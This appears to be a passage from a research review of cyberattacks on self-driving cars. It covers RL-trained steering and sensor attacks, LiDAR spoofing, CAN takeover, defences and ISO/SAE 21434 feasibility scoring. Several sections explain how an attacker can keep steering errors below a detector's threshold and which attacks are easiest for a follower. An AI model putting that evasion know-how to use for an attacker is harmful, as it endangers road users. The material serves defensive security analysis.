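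A third driver in the 2025 paper helps separate the effect of RL from the effect of the driver's inputs. Wu and colleagues trained this driver by RL too, but gave it eight numbers instead of images, including the car's speed and its deviation from the planned direction. Like the modular driver, which also received precise path data but did not use RL, it stayed stable under small errors and got much worse once they passed a threshold. The end-to-end driver's imprecision therefore probably came from its use of images, not from RL. Wu and colleagues tested only one driver of each kind on one road, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

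Modular design alone probably does not explain why the modular driver was protected. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, warns that false data can enter a modular car between any two stages and reach the controls. The driver in that thesis used one trained network to find the lane and another to choose the steering angle, so it had no conventional controller to correct their errors.

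### Could someone do this to a real car?

Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker, with help from a dishonest garage, could interfere with the steering through the CAN bus or electromagnetically. The Leaf demonstration supports the claim about the CAN bus, since outsiders did reach the steering through the car's network, but they sent a ready-made command to turn the wheel. For bounded interference, an attacker must decode the ordinary steering messages, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and change them ten times a second without setting off conflict checks like the Jeep's.

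Their simulation also gives the attacker an advantage that access to the bus might not provide. It adds the error before the software blends the new adjustment with the previous command, and the altered command becomes the starting point for the next one. This would happen if the attacker were inside the driving computer, or if the computer read back the actual angle of the wheels. If the computer remembered the command it had sent, an attacker on the bus who shifted each message by 10% would shift the steering by only 10%, and the same budget of ε = 1 would be far less dangerous.

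An attacker who uses electromagnetic interference doesn't need to decode messages. Wu and colleagues suggest aiming it at the electric power steering, and call the method non-intrusive because it doesn't require breaking into the car's network. But someone would have to install a transmitter close to the right cable during maintenance. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on such interference but didn't test it themselves. Their simulated attacker chose a precise error at every step, and it's doubtful that interference from a nearby transmitter could reproduce that in a moving car.

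Tampering at a garage is the most believable part of the argument, because owners routinely leave their cars with people who could hide a small device inside. UC San Diego researchers reported in 2026 that anti-theft devices installed by dealers had made about two million cars easier to steal, because a thief could connect to the device by Bluetooth and unlock the doors. The dealers meant no harm and the devices didn't affect the steering, but the case shows that extra electronics can end up in many cars without the owners understanding the risk. A dishonest mechanic could also just damage the brakes, but an electronic attack lets the attacker choose the moment and perhaps make the crash look like a driving error.

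The attacker also has to train the attack beforehand. Wu and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they trained it against an exact copy of the victim. The camera version needed about 60,000 steps, or 100 minutes of simulated driving, which is easy for anyone with the copy and a realistic simulator. Obtaining a company's driving software would be much harder. The camera version also relied on the simulator to label everything in its images as road, car and so on. A real attacker would need software to do this, and that software would sometimes make mistakes.

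### Learned attacks designed to avoid detection

Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker to push a simulated vehicle off its path without setting off a detector. The attacker could add errors to the vehicle's speed and steering angle. A conventional controller, not an RL policy, drove the vehicle, which followed the simple bicycle model with added noise.

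At each step, the detector compared where the vehicle seemed to be with where its commands should have taken it, and raised an alarm if the gap was too large. The attacker's reward rose with the vehicle's distance from its path and with each step that escaped detection, and fell with the energy used. Wang and colleagues trained it with two common RL methods, SAC and PPO:

| Attack | Method | Share of attacks detected | Tracking error | Energy used |
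|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | SAC | 7.1% | 3,154 | 10,007 |
| Long | PPO | 8.3% | 1,362 | 4,079 |
| Short | SAC | 13.4% | 3,215 | 10,005 |
| Short | PPO | 15.2% | 1,460 | 4,450 |

The SAC attacker looks more dangerous than the PPO attacker. It pushed the vehicle more than twice as far off course by Wang and colleagues' measure and was detected slightly less often. They prefer PPO, which was more stable in training and used less energy, but someone trying to crash a car is unlikely to care much about energy.

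The low detection rates may be less alarming than they seem. If they are per time step, as the detector's step-by-step output suggests, a detector that catches 8.3% of steps has about a 58% chance of raising at least one alarm in ten steps and a 99% chance in fifty. This assumes the steps are independent, which they probably aren't, since an attacker that has found a way to stay hidden may keep using it. Wang and colleagues also don't report the detector's false alarm rate or how well it caught random errors of the same size, so the low rates could be partly due to an insensitive detector.

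Wu and colleagues tested their attacker with a range of budgets, accepting that only some would escape notice, and didn't reward it for avoiding a detector. The driver it attacked could see traffic and brake, but there was no detector. Wang and colleagues included a detector in their tests but left out traffic. An attacker on a real road would have to deal with both. Wang and colleagues plan to try their method on real vehicles.

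## Which defences work against which attack

A defence can stop an attack only if it acts after the point where the attacker interferes. Comparing camera and LiDAR data can expose a dazzled camera, but not malware that overwrites the car's position after the comparison or an attacker who changes the steering command on its way to the wheels.

### Checking the readings

The earliest check, pulse fingerprinting, happens inside the LiDAR sensor. The sensor sends pairs of pulses with a varying gap and rejects returns with the wrong gap. If the attacker can't match the gap, it is hard to place a false object precisely. Fingerprinting helps less against a flood of pulses, which still hid the distant pedestrian in Sato and colleagues' road test. Some false pulses will have the right gap by chance, and rejecting the others doesn't recover the real reflection they drowned out. Fingerprinting also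 can't detect an attack that uses a real board beside the road, because the board reflects the sensor's own pulses.

A car can also measure the same quantity with different sensors and compare the results. Suppose it estimates its lateral position once from a camera and once from LiDAR and a map, each with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The two estimates then typically differ by about 14 centimetres. At 50 comparisons a second, ordinary noise would trigger an alarm set at three times that difference about every seven seconds. Raising the threshold to five times, or about 70 centimetres, cuts this to one false alarm in ten hours.

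An attacker who shifts one estimate by 30 centimetres for two seconds then has about an 80% chance of going undetected. But if the software averages the estimates, the car moves over by only 15 centimetres. (Both calculations assume that errors are normally distributed and independent from one comparison to the next, which makes the sensors look better than they are.) With only two estimates, the software can't determine which one is false, so it needs a third, or a safe response such as slowing down.

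*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides some evidence that a second source of information protects a driving system as a whole. It tested whether calculated patterns could stop or steer several drivers from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of self-driving software. Some patterns fooled a driver's neural network, but in some drivers a feedback controller or a rule based on satellite position overrode the network's prediction. The satellite-based rule helps only if the attacker does not tamper with the satellite signal.

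Software can also compare the readings with what a car can physically do. This would probably have caught the false readings in the 2024 experiment. On a 10-metre track, the smaller error that He and colleagues introduced makes the car appear to jump half a metre sideways in one 20-millisecond control step. A car travelling at 120 km/h and heading outwards by 0.1 radians moves about 7 centimetres sideways in that time.

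An attacker can avoid the jump by introducing the error gradually. Once it is in place, a constant position error is invisible to this check, because the relation

$$\dot d = v\sin\theta$$

contains only the rate at which d changes. Shifting every position reading by 30 centimetres leaves both sides the same, so only an independent measurement of position can expose it. And none of these checks would stop the malicious maintainer in the 2024 threat model, whose code could change d and θ after the checks and just before the policy receives them.

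After detecting false data, the car still has to drive. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reconstruction and Memory Feedback Control for Path Tracking under Penetrative Cyber-attacks*, combine detection with a method that reconstructs the corrupted signals. They designed it to keep a car on its path even when an attacker has compromised all its sensors. But with no trustworthy sensor left, any reconstruction has to rely on earlier readings and a model of the car, and its errors grow over time. If the last good heading was off by half a degree, a car at 50 km/h drifts 12 centimetres a second and crosses the line of a 3.5-metre lane after about seven seconds, which may be long enough to stop.

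### Training on false readings

Some errors are too small for any check to notice, so researchers train policies to tolerate them. If a policy knows the largest possible error ε, it can treat every state within ε of its observation as possible and choose the action with the best worst case:

$$a = \arg\max_a \ \min_{\|s-o\|\le\varepsilon} Q(s,a)$$

For example, if a car measures a gap of 30 metres and ε is 5 metres, it drives as though the gap could be 25 metres. This slows the car unnecessarily whenever the reading was accurate.

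In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), this kind of training assumes that the attacker changes only the observation, never the action or the road, and that the learner knows ε or an upper bound on it. The training updates also use the true state, which a simulator can provide. Changes larger than ε, such as those made with image generators, fall outside the threat model. Lines painted on a road would usually fall outside it too, because they change a few pixels by a lot.

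Choosing how strongly to attack during training is hard. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an attack's effects build up over a run, so one that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the policy nothing to learn from. An attack that is too weak doesn't make the policy robust.

Two recent methods train drivers to turn left across traffic in SUMO, where the driver controls only acceleration. IGCARL, the method in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, rewards its attacker only for collisions, not for lowering the driver's return. Training is therefore a general-sum game, where the attacker's gain needn't equal the driver's loss.

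IGCARL's driver learns under two constraints. When it receives a false observation, its action must stay close to the one it would take on the true observation. On true observations, it must avoid actions that the attacker's network rates as likely to cause a collision.

CARRL, the criticality-aware method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, also lets the attacker act only a few times per run, so it learns to wait for critical moments. Because this makes attacks rare in the training data, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them.

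The table gives collision rates for both methods. Of the six comparison drivers, three were trained with ordinary RL, two with safety constraints, and one with DARRL, an earlier method that also trains against false readings.

| Largest error ε | IGCARL | Best comparison driver | CARRL | Best comparison driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 0.6% | – | – |
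| 0.03 | 25.5% | 42.8% | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 31.8% | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | – | – | 38.7% | 61.3% |

IGCARL and CARRL both help against larger errors, but with the smallest error, IGCARL was no better than DARRL and slightly worse than an ordinary RL driver. Their headline gains use different measures. IGCARL's 27.9% is a relative improvement in the rate of successful turns, from 68.2% to 87.2%, while CARRL's 22.66% is a percentage-point difference between collision rates.

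IGCARL's driver crashed twice as often under an attack budget of ε = 0.03 as under ε = 0.05, even though an attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can. Unless the driver differed between the two tests, the attack used at 0.05 was well short of the strongest possible, and the true worst-case crash rate at that budget is at least the 25.5% measured at 0.03.

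CARRL slows the car more than IGCARL does. Without an attack, CARRL's driver averaged 11.0 metres per second, 15% slower than the fastest comparison driver, while IGCARL's was about 4% slower. (The text of *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* gives 2.5%, but its table implies 4%.) Lower speed prevents some collisions by itself. At the simulator's maximum braking, a car at CARRL's average speed stops in 28% less distance than one at the fastest driver's. A comparison with an ordinary driver held to the same speed would have shown how much of CARRL's protection comes from driving slowly and how much from resisting false readings.

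These results don't show which of the two methods is better. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* doesn't compare against IGCARL, and the drivers tested in both papers perform differently in each. For example, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of runs without an attack in one paper and 18.3% in the other.

I would expect less from either method in an off-centre turn.

A controller that sets only a car's speed can brake when its readings are in doubt, but one that also steers has no steering angle that is always safe, because a car in a bend leaves its lane if it steers too little or too much. Slowing down gives this controller more time, but it still has to steer by readings that may be false.

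### Authenticating the steering command

Carmakers can add a message authentication code to a CAN message so that the receiving unit can check who sent it. The code is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message, a counter and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the tags differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. A single message barely moves the wheels, and with a 24-bit tag, an attacker making 50 guesses a second would need almost four days on average to get one accepted.

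Authentication works only if the attacker doesn't have the key. It should stop an intruder in the entertainment system from imitating the driving computer. But an intruder inside the driving computer, as in the 2024 steering attack, can use that computer's key to send false commands with valid authentication tags. Authentication also doesn't protect the analog cable to the steering motor or prevent an attacker from blocking messages.

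Authenticating only the steering messages might not have prevented the attack on the Nissan Leaf, because the driver-assistance unit that moved the wheel would have had a valid key. To prevent it, the gateway needed to block the diagnostic message that triggered the unit, or the unit needed to reject that message while the car was moving.

### Staying below a detector's threshold

A physical-consistency detector, like the one that Wang, Li and Shi's attacker had to evade, checks whether the car moves as expected from its commands. It therefore works the same way whether someone changed the command in software, on the bus or in the cable. But it needs accurate motion readings, so an attacker who can also falsify those can hide the effect of the changed command.

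Wu and colleagues describe a common design, which averages the squared prediction error over a window of $w$ steps and raises an alarm if

$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 > \tau$$

where $y$ is the measured value, $\hat y$ the prediction and τ the threshold. If the squared errors so far in the window add up to $E$, an attacker can add an error δ without an alarm as long as

$$|\delta| \le \sqrt{\tau w - E}$$

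Suppose the detector averages the squared steering-angle error over 20 steps, or two seconds, and has a threshold of one degree squared. If there are no normal errors, an attacker can stay within the threshold with either a single error of about 4.5 degrees or a steady error of one degree. At 50 km/h, with a 3-metre wheelbase and no correction by the driver, the single error moves the car about one metre sideways by the end of the window, while the steady error moves it 2.2 metres. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so small, persistent errors work better for the attacker.

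Engineers can't simply lower the threshold, because it has to exceed the model's largest normal error or the detector will raise false alarms. A simple model is least accurate in hard turns, where the tyres slip. If the threshold is the same everywhere, it has to allow for those turns, so an attacker can interfere more on easier stretches of road without being detected. If engineers raise it only in turns, the attacker can interfere more there, where an off-centre car has the least room.

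Averaging the errors with their signs, instead of squaring them, would make a steady push easier to detect. Random errors of one degree average out to about 0.2 degrees over 20 steps, but a steady one-degree push still averages one degree. Crosswinds and sloping roads also push steadily, so this detector needs some tolerance too.

Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker usually doesn't know the detector's threshold or window, and so can't calculate the largest error that would go undetected. They also note that an attack that escapes the detector may still fail, because the controller keeps correcting the car's course.

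### Training against altered steering

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker altered its engine commands at every step. An ordinary policy's average reward fell from 2.21 to 0.74 under attack, a ​level that corresponds to crashing or flying out of view. The policy trained under attack averaged 2.21 without an attack and 2.39 with one. When the attacker could spread its changes more evenly across the engines, training took longer and the policy's reward without an attack fell to 1.74. Tan and colleagues claim protection only against attacks similar to those used in training.

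Training alongside an active attacker can ruin normal performance. When Nie and colleagues tested the methods of Tessler and colleagues on a simulated four-legged robot, the better of the two earned 705 without an attack, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training. Their own method doesn't train a separate attacker. It learns an additional score for each action that assumes the worst permitted error at every later step:

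$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\rho} Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\,a'+\delta)\Big]$$

The policy then maximises a mixture of this score and the ordinary one. On the same robot, this raised the reward under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,853 and also improved normal performance, to 6,228. On a hopping robot, the reward under the strongest attack rose only from 621 to 914. None of these tests involved driving.

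For driving, the evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who continued training their end-to-end motorway driving controller while the camera-based attacker interfered with its steering, with attack budgets from 0 to 1. The controller then followed its path more accurately under attack, but less accurately under little or no attack, because it had lost some of its normal driving ability. Including more runs without an attack reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

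In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, Wu, Lou and colleagues also tried a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network for normal driving and adds a second one trained on attacks. Under attack, it did better than fine-tuning, and it preserved normal driving. However, switching between the two networks depended on the attack budget, which a real car would have to estimate from its own movement.

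Wu and colleagues' later path-correction system, published in 2025, combines the modular driver's feedback controller with a correction policy trained by RL. A detector based on a simple model of the car's motion turns on the correction policy. They report that the system reduced the car's deviation from its path by up to 78% under attack.

The combination makes sense because the modular driver already copes well with small errors, which are the ones a detector is most likely to miss. But some errors may be too large for the feedback controller to correct and too small for the detector to catch. The detector also has to be fast, since the quickest collision in the 2023 tests took only three control steps. The 78% figure is a reduction in path error, which needn't mean 78% fewer collisions.

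### Does protection against one attack carry over to the other?

No published driving experiment seems to train a policy against false readings and test it against altered steering, or the reverse. IGCARL and CARRL trained against false readings, while Wu and colleagues trained against altered steering. The nearest evidence is from Xiong and Chang, who found that a policy that resisted one kind of false data could be vulnerable to another.

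In theory, a policy that withstands every altered action within a wide enough range is also safe from false readings. But training doesn't produce a policy that withstands them all, and it may teach behaviour that helps against one type of attack but makes the policy more vulnerable to the other.

The linear controller from earlier, with $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.1$ radians per metre, shows how. If an attacker adds a constant error $\delta_u$ to its steering on a straight road, the car settles at

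$$d = \frac{\delta_u}{k_2}$$

A controller that reacts more strongly therefore resists altered steering better. Doubling both gains has these effects:

| Attack | Original gains | Doubled gains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering error of 1 degree | Car settles 17 cm off-centre | 9 cm |
| Constant position error of 30 cm | Car settles 30 cm off-centre | 30 cm |
| Sudden position error of 30 cm | Steering jumps by 1.7 degrees | 3.4 degrees |

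Training against altered steering would favour the doubled gains, which don't help against a constant false position and make the car react more violently to a sudden one. Training against false readings can have the opposite effect. IGCARL and CARRL both penalise a policy for changing its action when its observations are falsified. If the policy learned to react less in general, it would also correct real drift more slowly. A policy that ignored its observations entirely would be immune to false readings but couldn't correct even a tiny steering error.

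Slowing down for bends and staying near the centre of the lane should help against both attacks, because they give the controller more room for error. Testing each kind of trained controller against both attacks would show which effect is larger, and would need only simulators that researchers already have.

### When the attacker controls the steering completely

Robust training works by changing what the policy does, so it can't affect the steering if the policy's command never reaches the wheels. In the mixing model, where the car carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$, a policy steering fully left against an attacker steering fully right produces

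$$(1-\alpha) - \alpha = 1 - 2\alpha$$

If α is below 0.5, the policy can still turn the wheels left. Above 0.5, the attacker decides which way the wheels turn, however well the policy has learned, and at α = 1 the policy's command has no effect.

The brakes may still work during an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker pushes a car travelling at 50 km/h across a half-metre margin in half a second, at 4 m/s². If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and turning uses 4 m/s², about 6.9 m/s² remains for braking. Braking as soon as the attack began would cut the speed to about 38 km/h at the line and reduce the energy of an impact there by 44%. The car would still leave its lane, and any delay in detecting the attack would reduce the benefit. The brakes also need their own controller and a separate connection, because an intruder who can reach both systems could disable them, as the Jeep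 hackers did.

A steering unit can also limit how quickly sideways acceleration builds up. With a limit of 5 m/s² each second, the same attacker needs 0.84 seconds instead of 0.5 to push the car over the line. This reduces a full takeover to a bounded attack, but it also restricts emergency swerves, and it fails if the attacker controls the steering unit itself.

Wu and colleagues recommend a design that switches to a different driving policy when it detects an attack. A separate safety controller could do the same job with simpler software, for example by holding the lane and stopping. If the attacker is in the driving computer, the safety controller can take over as long as it has its own sensors and its own link to the steering. If the attacker is in the steering unit or on the cable to the motor, the safety controller's commands pass through the same compromised part, so it can only brake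 unless the car has a second way to steer.

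## Rating how feasible each attack is

Which defences a carmaker should pay for depends partly on how hard each attack is to carry out. Calling an attack "realistic" or "theoretical" doesn't show what makes it hard or how close it is to becoming easy. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, offers a more explicit method. An annex gives three example ways of rating feasibility, and the most detailed, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for five things an attack requires.

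### The attack-potential rating

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the annex's point values, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists the same ones:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
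| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The total is the sum of the five scores:

$$S = T + E + K + W + Q$$

A higher total means a harder attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low from 25. The largest step on the time scale is between attacks that take up to a month and those that take up to six months. It adds 13 points, almost the full width of the "high" band.

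One of the other two methods in the annex rates an attack only by the attacker's route into the car. The rating is high if the attack works over a network, medium if it works from nearby, low if it needs local access, and very low if it needs physical access. An internet attack that took a team of specialists a year would therefore rate higher than a device that anyone could hide in the car in five minutes. Breier and Hou show that the third method, which uses a formula from general computer security, also rates every physical attack very low.

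The five-factor method avoids this, but its ratings depend heavily on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou score four cases of an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit accept unauthorised software, with identical electronics in each case. The first person to develop the attack scores 27 (very low feasibility). Someone who repeats a published version on their own car scores 11 (high). The same person scores 15 (medium) if they work in a garage with access to customers' cars, and 21 (low) if they have to get into a stranger's car unnoticed.

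Breier and Hou also warn that feasibility must be interpreted differently for sensor spoofing and electromagnetic interference. The five factors suit attacks on electronic units, which an attacker can buy and study on a bench, whereas a roadside attack has to work on a car that drives past once.

### Scores for five attacks

The scores below are the author's estimates, not published ratings. In each case the attacker wants a moving car to leave its lane or hit something. A first attacker starts from published research and must make the method work on a particular type of car. A follower already has a method that works on that type and any software it needs, but must still get the equipment and reach the car. The points follow the order of the first table: time, expertise, knowledge, window and equipment.

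| Attack | First attacker | Rating | Follower | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside LiDAR spoofing | 17 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 7 = 36 | Very low | 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 7 = 21 | Low |
| Painted lines | 17 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 31 | Very low | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | High |
| Readings falsified by an insider's code | 4 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 18 | Medium | 1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 12 | High |
| Remote steering takeover | 17 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 33 | Very low | 0 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7 | High |
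| Bounded interference from a hidden device | 19 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 45 | Very low | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 7 = 15 | Medium |

LiDAR spoofing scores high on expertise and equipment because Sato and colleagues needed a team of nine from two universities and a tracking and laser system they built themselves. It scores zero on knowledge because anyone can buy the sensor and study it. The window of opportunity is moderate because the attacker needs a straight, flat road, a sensor at a known height, and an object in the car's path to hide.

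Paint is cheap and anyone can get to a road, so almost all the difficulty of a painted-line attack is in finding a pattern that misleads a particular driving network. Finding one requires a copy of the network, which a company would normally keep confidential. Once someone has found a pattern that works, a person with no technical training could reproduce it overnight.

For the insider, the estimate allows up to a month to write the change and get it through review by colleagues. Altering the steering instead would take the same insider similar work but less knowledge of the policy, which would reduce the knowledge score from 7 to 3 and the total from 18 to 14. By this method, the attack that He and colleagues called theoretical is slightly more feasible than the one they called realistic.

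The scores for a remote takeover are based on the Nissan Leaf demonstration. An attacker can buy the same model and take it apart, so knowledge scores zero. But initial access in the demonstration was over Bluetooth, so an attacker must get close to the victim's car at least once.

The hidden device gets the highest difficulty score because the attacker has to decode the car's steering messages, obtain driving software to train against and build something that changes the messages in time. The estimate here assumes a dishonest workshop, and Breier and Hou rate a workshop's window of opportunity as moderate.

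All these totals measure the effort an attack takes, on the assumption that it then works. Tests on real vehicles support this assumption for LiDAR spoofing and, to some extent, for remote takeover. Painted lines have misled RL drivers only in simulators, so the follower with a score of 1 is still hypothetical and may remain so.

### Judgements that change a rating

Changing a single judgement is often enough to move an attack into a different band:

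| Attack | Changed judgement | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR spoofing, follower | The car is in a tight bend, so the window is difficult | 21, low | 27, very low |
| LiDAR spoofing, follower | Someone sells suitable equipment, so it is no longer bespoke | 21, low | 18, medium |
| Painted lines, first attacker | The driving software is public | 31, very low | 24, low |
| Insider's code, first attacker | Knowledge scores zero because the insider already has it | 18, medium | 11, high |
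| Insider's code, first attacker | The company guards the information strictly | 18, medium | 22, low |
| Remote takeover, first attacker | The team succeeds within a month | 33, very low | 20, low |
| Hidden device, follower | The attacker breaks into a parked car instead of using a garage | 15, medium | 21, low |

The insider attack is the hardest to rate. The knowledge scale measures how closely a company guards its information, which makes sense for an outsider but less so for an employee who reads that information every day. Depending on how the rater handles this, the same attack by the same employee gets a feasibility rating of high, medium or low.

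For painted lines, public software would probably shorten the search as well. If the attacker needed only a month, the total would fall to 11 and the rating would rise from very low to high.

The first attacker's rating for the hidden device is the most stable. Even if the work took less than a day, the total would be 26, which still gives a rating of very low. The same change would raise the other three very low ratings to medium.

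Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, expect different experts to choose different levels, and point out that a numerical scheme can't remove that uncertainty. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who find that analysts interpret the window of opportunity, in particular, very differently. A four-point gap, like the one between the insider's two attacks, is therefore too small to prove much, though it does count against ranking them in the opposite order.

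Breier and Hou recommend scoring by default for a follower, someone who uses an existing method, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. With this default, three of the five attacks rate high. The default seems too pessimistic for painted lines, because there is no working method to follow. It is more reasonable for remote takeover, although a software fix would block that attack and the analyst would have to redo the rating.

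### Feasibility and severity

ISO/SAE 21434 rates how feasible an attack is separately from how much harm it would do, which it rates on a four-level impact scale from negligible to severe. It then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high.

All five attacks have a severe impact because any of them could kill someone. Their risk values differ because some are more feasible than others. The hidden device has a risk value of 2 for the first attacker to use it, and the remote takeover has a risk value of 5 for a later attacker who already has a working version. Rating the hidden device's impact as low because it is hard to build would count that difficulty twice, since the feasibility rating already includes it.

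One fatal crash also already gets the highest impact rating, severe, so the rating can't rise if the same attack reaches thousands of cars. The hidden device affects one car, while an insider's code could reach every car that installs the next update. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou ask separately whether a successful attack extends beyond the unit that the attacker reached. If it does, they require stronger evidence that the car can resist it. Under the same test, the insider would be a much higher priority than the hidden device, whatever their exact scores.

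### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In many countries, a carmaker must complete a risk assessment of this kind to get a new type of car approved. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system. This is a set of processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks, from development until no car of that type remains in use. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

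The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each type of vehicle, add proportionate protections and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer. These tests must focus on the risks that the assessment rated high, but not be limited to them. A method that rates the feasibility of every physical attack as very low could therefore also make it less likely that those attacks are tested independently.

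After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring cars on the road and report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks. The vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigating them. The authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the manufacturer's reports or response are inadequate.

The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne. The 2020 Leaf predates both dates. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, where Waymo runs many of its robotaxis. Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so they must pass security requirements on to suppliers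 whose parts or software could create a risk. Manufacturers can choose their own scoring method, but UN meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs show that the official interpretation document refers to ISO/SAE 21434.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and four of the five attacks closely match entries on it. The list includes interference with sensors, software manipulated before an update, malicious diagnostic messages, and unauthorised hardware that intercepts messages inside the car. It has no entry for changes to the road. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, but UNECE defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a painted line leaves every component working. A manufacturer could therefore plausibly argue that painted lines fall outside the regulation.

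The required protections also vary in strength. A car must verify that messages from other vehicles are authentic. Malicious messages on its own CAN bus, unlike those from other vehicles, could turn the wheels, but Annex 5 says only that manufacturers "should" consider ways of detecting them.

### Which attacks have worked on real vehicles

Feasibility scores don't measure whether an attack exploits anything the policy has learned. As suggested at the start, one can test this by replacing the policy with a conventional controller. The table sorts the five attacks by that test and by whether anyone has carried them out on a real moving vehicle. The insider's code appears twice because its place in the table depends on the size of the false readings.

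| | Depends on the learned policy | Would also affect a conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on a real moving vehicle | None of the five | Roadside LiDAR spoofing, remote steering takeover |
| Not shown on a real moving vehicle | Painted lines, small calculated errors from an insider's code | Large errors from an insider's code, bounded interference from a hidden device |

Bounded interference belongs on the right because it also made the driver with a conventional feedback controller crash in tests by Wu and colleagues. Large false readings belong there too, since any controller that relies on its position reading will drive off the road if that reading is badly wrong.

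The painted-line attack depends on what a network has learned, but it isn't specific to RL, because it also misled a controller trained to imitate human drivers. The attack that comes closest to filling the empty cell is a printed sign that misled a robot vehicle through the meaning of its words.

The empty cell matches a wider gap in the research. Demontis and colleagues list 13 studies of attacks on driving and traffic tasks and conclude that such work "remain[s] largely simulator-based", likely, they suggest, because self-driving cars are expensive. They also find that only a minority of attacks use a realistic black-box setting.

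Testing an attack in a simulator leaves out much of the effort that the feasibility rating measures. The researcher has unlimited access to the car and no equipment to build, so two of the five factors effectively score zero. For the first attacker with a hidden device, those two factors account for 11 points. If the researcher also has a copy of the driving software, the simulator test leaves out 18 points in total, which is enough to make the difference between a high rating and a low one.

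### How far cars on the road use RL

Attacks that depend on an RL policy matter to the public only if cars on the road use one. Demontis and colleagues say that Waymo and Tesla use RL, but they cite another publication for this and don't specify which driving tasks it handles. According to Wu and colleagues, RL policies lack strict safety guarantees and their decisions are hard to explain, and both are significant barriers to real-world use.

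Both could be right, because RL can be a small part of how a company trains its software. In developers' own research, the role of RL varies. In 2018 the British company Wayve used RL to teach a real car to follow a lane, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. In 2022 Waymo researchers added RL to a policy that had learned from human driving, and found that this made it safer in difficult simulated situations. In 2025 Nvidia described a driving model that learned mainly from recorded data and then used RL to improve its reasoning.

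A developer may publish research on a method without installing it in customers' cars. Tesla publishes much less about its training than the other three. Some vehicles on the road in 2026 probably run software trained partly with RL, but outsiders can't tell how much of the steering it determines.

This limits what anyone can infer from attacks on simulated RL drivers. If a commercial system uses RL only to adjust a network that first learned from human driving, and a conventional controller then turns the wheels, it may have quite different weaknesses from the driver in the 2024 experiment. LiDAR spoofing and false steering commands are a concern for both.

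### Attacks outside research

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a malicious attacker making a self-driving car crash by falsifying its readings or altering its steering. The known incidents are much cruder. In 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, which made the cars stop, and in 2024 and 2025 crowds vandalised Waymo cars by setting fire to them.

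Thieves have unlocked and started ordinary cars with devices that send false CAN messages over the cars' internal networks, so people outside research can obtain and use such equipment when they can profit from it. Stealing a car pays much more than making one crash, which may explain the lack of attacks on steering better than technical difficulty does.

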